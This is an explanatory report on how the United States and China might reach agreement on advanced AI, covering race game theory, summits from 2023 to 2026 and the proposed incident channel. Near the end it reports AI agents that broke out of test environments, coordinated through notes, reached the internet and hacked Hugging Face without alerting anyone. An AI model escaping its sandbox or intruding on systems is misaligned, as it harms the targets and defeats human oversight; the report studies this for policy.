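# How the United States and China might reach agreement on advanced AI: the main proposals and the objections to them

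## Why agreement is hard

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable models at a given time, so a limit on those models would do little unless both governments joined it. The two governments agreed in 2023 to hold talks on the risks of AI, and researchers, former officials and company executives have since proposed plans that go much further. Most of these plans address loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many focus mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

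### What an agreement could contain

An "agreement" can commit the two governments to very little or to a great deal. Among the least demanding commitments are exchanging information about the risks they see and warning each other when an AI system causes an incident. They promised both in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American announcement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese one, which refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Although the terms differ, the two announcements describe the same thing. The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not just AI that is far more capable than humans.

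Limits on military use would require more of both countries. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) rates this as the most significant advance in the two countries' discussions up to then. Two years later, President Donald Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

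Limits on training or release would be the most demanding kind of agreement. They might be a cap on compute (the processing power used to train and run models, mostly from specialised chips), a requirement that models pass certain tests before release, or a halt to work on superintelligence. The United States and China have not agreed to any such limits.

Any of these proposals could be binding or informal. A binding agreement commits each state to an obligation, usually with rules for checking compliance and responding to breaches. An informal agreement is a shared statement, understanding or practice that creates no legal obligation, such as the presidents' understandings on nuclear and military AI. Even a binding agreement gives limited assurance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a public promise works because breaking it damages a state's credibility, and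 that no realistic commitment can outweigh the stakes once a state thinks its survival depends on the outcome.

A plan for reaching an agreement needs a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an action should lead to a result. If a plan proposes more summits as a way to get a treaty, for example, it needs to explain how the summits would lead to the treaty. That means explaining why both governments would want the agreement, what would determine its terms, and what would make them comply with it.

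### The race, in invented numbers

People who doubt that any plan can answer those questions usually argue that the two countries are in a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Its proponents argue that developers can build AGI soon and that the state that controls it first could dominate all the others. They add that a rival with that power would be a grave threat, and that the rival is already racing or soon will be. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies "win this race".

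In a simple example with invented numbers, two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −10. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, neither wins and each gets 0. But if either state races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead. A state that races while the other holds back therefore expects 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

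| What a state does | Expected payoff to that state | If p = 2% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the rival holds back | 10 − 110p | 7.8 | −12 |
| Holds back, as the rival does | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Races, as the rival does | −100p | −2 | −20 |
| Holds back while the rival races | −10 − 90p | −11.8 | −28 |

Joint restraint gives each state 4, so racing against a restrained rival is better when 10 − 110p is more than 4, which means p is below about 5.5%. In the 2% column, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (7.8 rather than 4) or races (−2 rather than −11.8). Both therefore race and get −2, though both would have preferred 4, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does little to prevent this outcome, because each state gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own.

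Above 5.5%, the game changes. At 20%, if one state holds back, the other gets 4 by also holding back and −12 by racing. Joint restraint is therefore stable, because neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call the same structure a "trust dilemma" and think it accurately describes a race to superintelligence.

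Fear alone may not produce an agreement, because joint racing is stable too. A state whose rival races expects −100p if it also races and −10 − 90p if it holds back, so racing is better by 10(1 − p), whether p is 2%, 20% or 90%. The rival's racing already endangers both states, and one that holds back faces defeat as well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result in a formal model, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's comparison and both race however large it is.

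Katzke and Futerman give their own numerical example. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it abstains, China has a 20% chance of building it. If the United States also considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction, it will choose to build.

Greater fear does reduce how much trust a state needs. With the invented payoffs, a state should hold back at p = 6% only if it is at least 94% confident that its rival will too. The required confidence falls to about 64% at p = 10% and to a third at p = 20%. Greater dread of losing raises it. If defeat means a loss of 50 instead of 10, the confidence a state needs at p = 20% rises from a third to about 71%.

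*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes that the point at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt does not depend on how bad losing is. In its model, if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. The essay is right about where the change happens, but a government that greatly fears losing can still rationally race well past that point.

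The governments must also see the same danger. If one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%, the first will race whatever happens, and the second, knowing this, will race too. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries see the same danger, in order to isolate the incentives. In their model, the first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that proceeds cautiously against a hasty rival still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half, and haste by either country reduces both payoffs by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the expected gain from hurrying alone exceeds the shared loss. When c is greater, cautious development by both becomes stable. But in every version they analyse,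 a country that expects its rival to hurry will want to hurry as well.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The invented example assumes that one state racing alone is exactly as dangerous as both racing. If a race by one state instead carried only half the catastrophe risk of a race by both, joint racing would stop being stable once the risk of a two-sided race passed about 18%, because above that level a state does better to hold back even if its rival does not. Much therefore depends on the factual question of whether one country's restraint makes the world safer while the other keeps racing.

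Some published models assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the risk of catastrophe at 15% if the winner raced. A cautious state might still win, and its caution would then reduce the risk. For two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that the outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win. Below about 1.6 times that value, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above that, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues interpret public statements and opinion polls since 2023 as signs that perceived risk is rising, though most of their evidence comes from Western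 countries and none of it measures what leaders in Beijing believe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game that runs over time. Their players are two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses limits the danger, at least until its rival catches up. At low risk, the only equilibrium is racing. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or pace, which means deliberately limiting speed so that safety work can keep up. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm facing high risk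 wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the game into a war of attrition.

Real governments also choose more than once, which ought to help because each can respond to the other's racing by racing too. Abraham and colleagues show that this threat can sustain caution when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given period and both sides are better off in the meantime if both are cautious than if both race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because once one side builds it, the other can no longer retaliate. The threat also works only if each side notices when the other breaks the agreement.

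### Two unlike countries

Unlike the states in the invented example, the United States and China are not identical. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a United Nations scientific panel report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In one outcome of the model of Roussel and colleagues, which closely fits this imbalance, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake. An American government has reason to fear that outcome, and a Chinese government has reason to object to a freeze on development because it would preserve a gap that China wants to close.

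Chinese developers rely heavily on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. A limit on open release would therefore hurt China more. Some Chinese developers also regard openness as a safety measure. When Zhipu released its GLM-130B model, it argued for wide access as a defence against harm.

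The stated aims of the United States and China have little in common. Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he rejected these calls in October 2026, a week after the summit that produced the dialogue. China presents itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Camp and Bachman find that the two governments also disagree about the role of the United Nations and the values that rules for AI should express.

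Observers disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of such a race. Sceptics of a pause point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. A company's roadmap is weak evidence of a state's intentions. But in a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, Washington will race if it believes China is racing, even if that belief is wrong, and Beijing will do the same if it believes the United States is racing.

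### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground by comparing what each side had written for its own public. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Researchers read each document in its original language, sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed, and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

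They found strong overlap on the risks of AI systems that are unreliable or that tell users too little about how they work. On governance, the two sides agreed most on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, testing, outside audits and licensing, and weak on privacy, liability and controls on inputs such as compute.

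Agreement is strongest on ordinary product safety, where neither country gives up any advantage by being careful, and weaker on the subjects that matter in a race. The researchers rated agreement on "dangerous capabilities" as moderate, but the two countries approach the subject differently. In American documents, the concern is whether a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A Chinese draft safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape human oversight, but far more discussion of these risks on the American side.

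This kind of comparison cannot show what either government would give up, or whether it expects the other to keep its word. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that documents may not show how officials apply a rule in practice, and that the topics with the most common ground are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies rather than the government, and two of the most detailed were draft laws by scholars. The American material also went out of date quickly. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

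## Talks between the two governments, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have chosen official diplomacy as their route to an agreement. It is meant to work gradually. Leaders meet and tell their officials to talk. Through regular talks, each side learns what the other fears, which makes a small commitment possible, and keeping small commitments makes larger ones easier to accept. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) think substantial cooperation is unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as a field of economic and military competition, but that modest steps could lead to deeper diplomatic ties.

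If the race is a stag hunt, talks could matter a great deal. Each state needs some confidence in its rival's restraint before it holds back itself, and regular meetings might supply that confidence. But a state planning to race also benefits if its rival holds back, so it too has reason to sound cautious. Reassuring words therefore reveal little about a state's plans. A written commitment reveals somewhat more, since breaking it damages the state's credibility, and so does any step that a state planning to race would rather avoid. It is therefore important to distinguish, for each meeting since 2023, what the two governments wrote down from what one of them only said afterwards.

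### From San Francisco to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. The agreement committed them only to talks, which officials held in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, technology specialists from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry department that manages relations with North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The science ministry, the economic planners, the internet regulator and the industry ministry supported the Chinese side. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw AI as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much as it had seen climate talks.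 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, adds that neither government put its arms-control officials in charge.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, shared project or rules. Each government published its own summary. The Americans, who had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, called the talks "candid and constructive". The Chinese, who had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". China wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules for AI, whereas the United States preferred to speak of "global consensus" and avoided words like "rules" and "standards". The two sides later agreed to a second round but never held it.

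The talks produced one commitment in 2024. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, the White House announced that both affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This came a year after the San Francisco summit and was about the easiest commitment available, since the United States had already adopted a similar rule for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and no one had accused China of planning to let a machine launch its missiles. The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, not AI that might inform that decision, such as software that interprets early-warning data. It also gives neither side a way to check on the other.

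The two governments agreed on the Lima sentence even though China had suspended separate talks on nuclear weapons in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In mid-2026, the Asia Society analysis still described the sentence as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva channel did not continue after Biden left office in January 2025. Geopolitechs reports that the Trump administration showed little enthusiasm for reviving it, and that negotiations that touched on AI were mostly about chips.

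### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House published no matching statement, and the American position appeared only in interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump replied "That could be", but added that guardrails were hard to propose while the two were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

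The two accounts differ in purpose as well as form. Guo spoke of improving the governance of AI for the common welfare of the world. Bessent described a narrower aim, stopping third parties from obtaining dangerous models, which would not require either government to slow down. China may also have wanted the dialogue for reasons largely unrelated to AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that Xi's broader talk of "strategic stability" seemed designed to extend the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls.

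### The Washington summit, September 2026

The dialogue began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss tariffs and related matters. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of its account of the day. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The ministry was counting only talks held within those consultations, so it was not denying that the Geneva talks had taken place, but it did not present the New York talks as a continuation of them.

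Xi arrived in Washington that week on a state visit. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts what the two presidents said on 24 September. Xi said that AI development should remain "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Both governments nevertheless issued written statements when the visit ended. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz, the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and the Chinese name for the dialogue from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

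| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "artificial intelligence" |

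The two texts agree on everything of substance but use different terms for the technology. No such comparison was possible after the Beijing summit, because only China had published a text. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's state news agency still called it artificial intelligence that same day. One government's written report of an agreement therefore does not necessarily describe what the other government will do.

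The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen summit, November 2026

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This was the most detailed agenda any American official had given, but China's public summary did not list those topics, as EconoTimes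 points out.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that he said that day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

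Bessent then described a much larger result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks includes such an agreement. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same phrase in Washington two months before, so the phrase does not confirm that the presidents agreed on anything new about weapons.

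If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is much broader than the Lima sentence, since it covers all military decisions that use AI and not just the use of nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because the Lima sentence calls for human control and Bessent spoke only of involvement, which could mean no more than an officer approving a list of targets that a machine has drawn up. Taken literally, though, "always" would require more than either navy could accept, because both have ship-mounted guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. An understanding this broad needs definitions before anyone can judge whether it is being kept, and neither government has offered any.

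### What the incident channel lacks

The channel for AI incidents is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. They have not said who would staff it, which incidents would call for a warning, how soon a warning should come or how the other side should respond. Bessent has said only that each government should promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. In 2026, several AI agents broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, and it is unclear from the published texts whether such a case would call for a warning.

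These gaps could make the channel useless in the situation it is meant for. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An American model that escaped and began probing Chinese networks would look to Beijing very much like an American cyberattack. A warning would help only if Chinese officials believed it, and they would have to decide quickly.

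Some people on the Chinese side seem to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and published an outline of the November agenda, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Its sources said that time had been short in September, so the two sides had left the specifics for the next session. The outline begins with a shared classification of risks, including what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control. It then covers rules on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. The last item is to place the discussion in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

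The reporting rules would be both valuable and hard to accept because of what reports would disclose. A government that reports an incident admits that its developers lost control of a model, and it may reveal what the model can do. A state planning to race would want to hide both facts, so honest reports would give the other side evidence about a government's intentions that it could not get from speeches. It would also learn something about those intentions if an incident the government had not reported later became public. But a state that fears losing the race also has good reason to keep the threshold for reporting vague.

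A government may not answer even when the line works. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with its defence minister. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might prevent even that.

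### Whether the November round took place

There is no clear sign that the dialogue met. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The two governments had not announced a separate date by 17 November, and neither appears to have reported a session by early December.

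Either government could claim that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. But the leaders left "minimum" undefined in that conversation, so they could not have settled which incidents to report or how soon. If officials met privately, neither government has told the public what they decided.

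### Who would carry out an agreement

The Asia Society analysis argues that neither the United States nor China has an institution that combines the functions needed to carry out an agreement on AI. If the two presidents agreed that no company should release a model above some level of hacking ability, someone would have to test the models, decide what the results meant for national security, weigh the cost to industry, deal with the other government and get decisions from top leaders. The analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to evaluate a model are not the people who can decide what happens to it.

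In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let CAISI test their advanced models, but testing is voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations.

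Other American agencies each have some of what the talks need. The National Security Agency has technical skill and great influence, but an intelligence service is an awkward choice for early talks with China. The National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead on frontier models, though that office mainly handles network defence. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, has secretly tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they might help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Bessent has the president's confidence and runs the talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury has not usually had a major role in AI policy. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for testing models before release, which is focused on hacking and voluntary for developers.

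Authority over AI is just as scattered in China. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planners, the Foreign Ministry, the security services and the armed forces all have a stake, and Beijing has not made any of them clearly responsible for judging the risks of frontier models. An American official who proposed a common danger threshold would not know which Chinese office could tell whether a model had crossed it. Chinese officials would worry that the US government could not make American companies respect the threshold, even if it could detect when a model crossed it.

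This objection explains some parts of the record better than others. The Asia Society analysis attributes the collapse of the Geneva channel mainly to its staffing, because generalists from the Foreign Ministry, the State Department and the National Security Council ran it without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. This seems to overstate the role of staffing. The incoming administration revoked Biden's AI order and took little interest in talks with China for more than a year, so the channel would probably have collapsed even if excellent model testers had run it. When the two presidents wanted a dialogue in 2026, they set one up, although neither government had closed the gap in technical capacity and authority. The analysis also accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental.

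The gap matters most for commitments that require measurement. The Lima sentence did not require a laboratory, because both governments know what a human decision to use nuclear weapons is. A limit on dangerous capabilities would require a laboratory, and so would a good incident channel, because someone on each side has to judge how serious a failure is.

The Asia Society expects a set of modest arrangements rather than a single treaty, reached over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare methods for testing models, diplomats and security officials would supervise those bodies, and the two governments would adopt narrow measures against risks that both already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Loss of control would be included only "in the most optimistic scenario", which is discouraging for anyone whose main concern is superintelligence. The analysis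 suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework already lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks of AI. Hacking would be harder to discuss, since the United States accuses China of breaking into its critical infrastructure.

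### Wider forums

Both governments have also been gathering other partners. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025, gives China a forum that it helped to design, but the United States is unlikely to make a deal there. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States has made its own arrangements, including a pact with nine countries on AI supply chains. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Mao Ning responded to that pact by criticising closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

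In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and it hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI there. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The channel between Washington and Beijing is also meant for disclosing incidents, so a shared definition of an incident agreed in one place could be used in the other. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind its members. A text that both Trump and Xi could sign might add little to what each has already said.

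### Progress or repeated starts

There is a reasonable case that the commitments are growing. In 2024 the two governments held one meeting on AI and produced one sentence about nuclear weapons. By the end of September 2026 both had announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel in nearly identical terms, and the presidents had discussed AI at three summits in little more than six months. Talks resumed even though Biden's successor is very unlike him and dislikes guardrails, which suggests that interest in the talks does not depend on one party or one set of officials.

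If the gradual theory is right, however, each step should build on the one before, and it is hard to find one that does. The talks seem to have restarted more than they have advanced. The National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry ran the 2024 talks, while the Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team ran the 2026 talks. China announced a new dialogue in May, both governments announced one in September, and Bessent presented it as new again in November, yet the only session that either government has publicly confirmed took place on the sidelines of a tariff negotiation. The Lima sentence is still the two governments' most specific written commitment on AI.

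Attaching AI to trade may help because the trade teams meet often; their September session was the eighth round. But the link also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. China has already dropped a discussion of catastrophic risk to protest about something else, when it suspended nuclear talks in 2024. A second AI session led by the same officials, ending in a written definition of an incident, would be the first good evidence that one step in the talks had led to another.

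The timing of the revival also suggests that a new generation of models, rather than earlier diplomacy, led the Americans to resume talks. Just before Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would start discussing guardrails, he described a sudden jump in the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He did not mention the earlier meetings in Geneva and Lima.

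## Agreement based on a shared threat

Fear of powerful models seems to have done more than earlier diplomacy to revive the talks in 2026, and some analysts want to build an agreement on that fear. They argue that the two governments will cooperate once both are afraid of the same thing, whether or not they trust each other. The eradication of smallpox is a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on it during the Cold War because the virus threatened everyone and neither country gained by letting it survive.

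### Misuse and loss of control

The AI danger most like smallpox is misuse by non-state actors, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to attack banks or a terrorist group that uses one to make a biological weapon. Both countries are potential victims, and Scott Singer points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that neither government can contain the danger alone, because people can misuse a model anywhere, whichever country built it. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, is far more sceptical of Beijing, but he agrees in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries.

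The incentives are fairly favorable to an agreement. An attacker will choose the least guarded model that is capable enough, so either country's safeguards achieve little if equally capable models from the other lack them. Each government therefore has reason to offer safeguards in exchange for the other's. Both would also give up little, since a model that refuses to help with a pathogen is still useful for nearly everything else.

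Open-weight models make the exchange less even. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in a Chinese roadmap for technical standards about the abuse of open-source models. Yet Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in July 2026. Hacking is a further complication because both governments do it and would like to keep the tools they deny to criminals.

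Loss of control gives the two governments different incentives than misuse does, because each state's own projects are a source of the danger. To reduce that danger, a government has to hold back its own companies, so it loses ground in the race while its rival shares the benefit. A deal on misuse requires no such sacrifice, which makes it easier to reach, but it does little about superintelligence.

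### The Center for American Progress proposal

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to base talks on the risk of losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, published it shortly before the September talks. The center wanted the two governments to tell each other what they feared and to begin discussing how they might pace frontier development, but it did not expect a treaty.

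The Center for American Progress bases its case for Chinese cooperation on the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. The party has gone to great lengths to suppress anything that might threaten its rule, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country would be such a threat. The center argues that the party probably believes it has Chinese laboratories under control and sees more danger in an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. Beijing should therefore be keen to learn how Washington intends to prevent that. The center calls this "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation", a description meant to reassure readers who doubt Chinese goodwill.

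Under the plan, the Americans would open with a technical briefing on a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, and would take questions from the Chinese. The proposal quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who thinks honestly showing what Americans are observing would be "a huge way to influence China". The Americans would then ask outright whether China was open to mechanisms for pacing. If both sides were interested, they would work towards five deliverables.

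| Proposed deliverable | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Both governments have announced an incident channel but no rules for using it |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing | No definition announced |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue was due by November, and neither government appears to have reported a session |
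| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | No declaration announced |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control and pacing | Separate statements in September, with no commitment on pacing |

In the fourth item, alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. According to the proposal, the United States might gain by publishing alignment research even if China published nothing, because Chinese models would then be less likely to go wrong. If so, that item hardly needs an agreement. The incident channel, the only deliverable that was clearly produced, doesn't require either country to slow down.

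The proposal covers objections in less detail. It mentions critics who think that China would negotiate in bad faith, that nobody could monitor or enforce a deal, and that a deal would weaken America. It replies that other experts and officials see an opportunity after the incidents, and that talking has little downside. This is a reasonable argument for holding a meeting, but it does not answer the objection about monitoring.

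### What changed after the incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reports in its summary of the later investigations that the company ran about 1,200 AI agents, some of which got out of their test environments, left notes for one another, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also hacked outside organisations. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

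There is little sign that the two governments' positions moved after OpenAI's disclosure in July, as they should have if a shared threat brings governments together. Xi gave a strong warning in Shanghai on 17 July, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and saying that AI must always remain under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, lists this speech first among the encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But Xi spoke four days before the disclosure, so it cannot have prompted his warning. In Washington in September, Xi repeated the point about human control and told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account quoted by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*.

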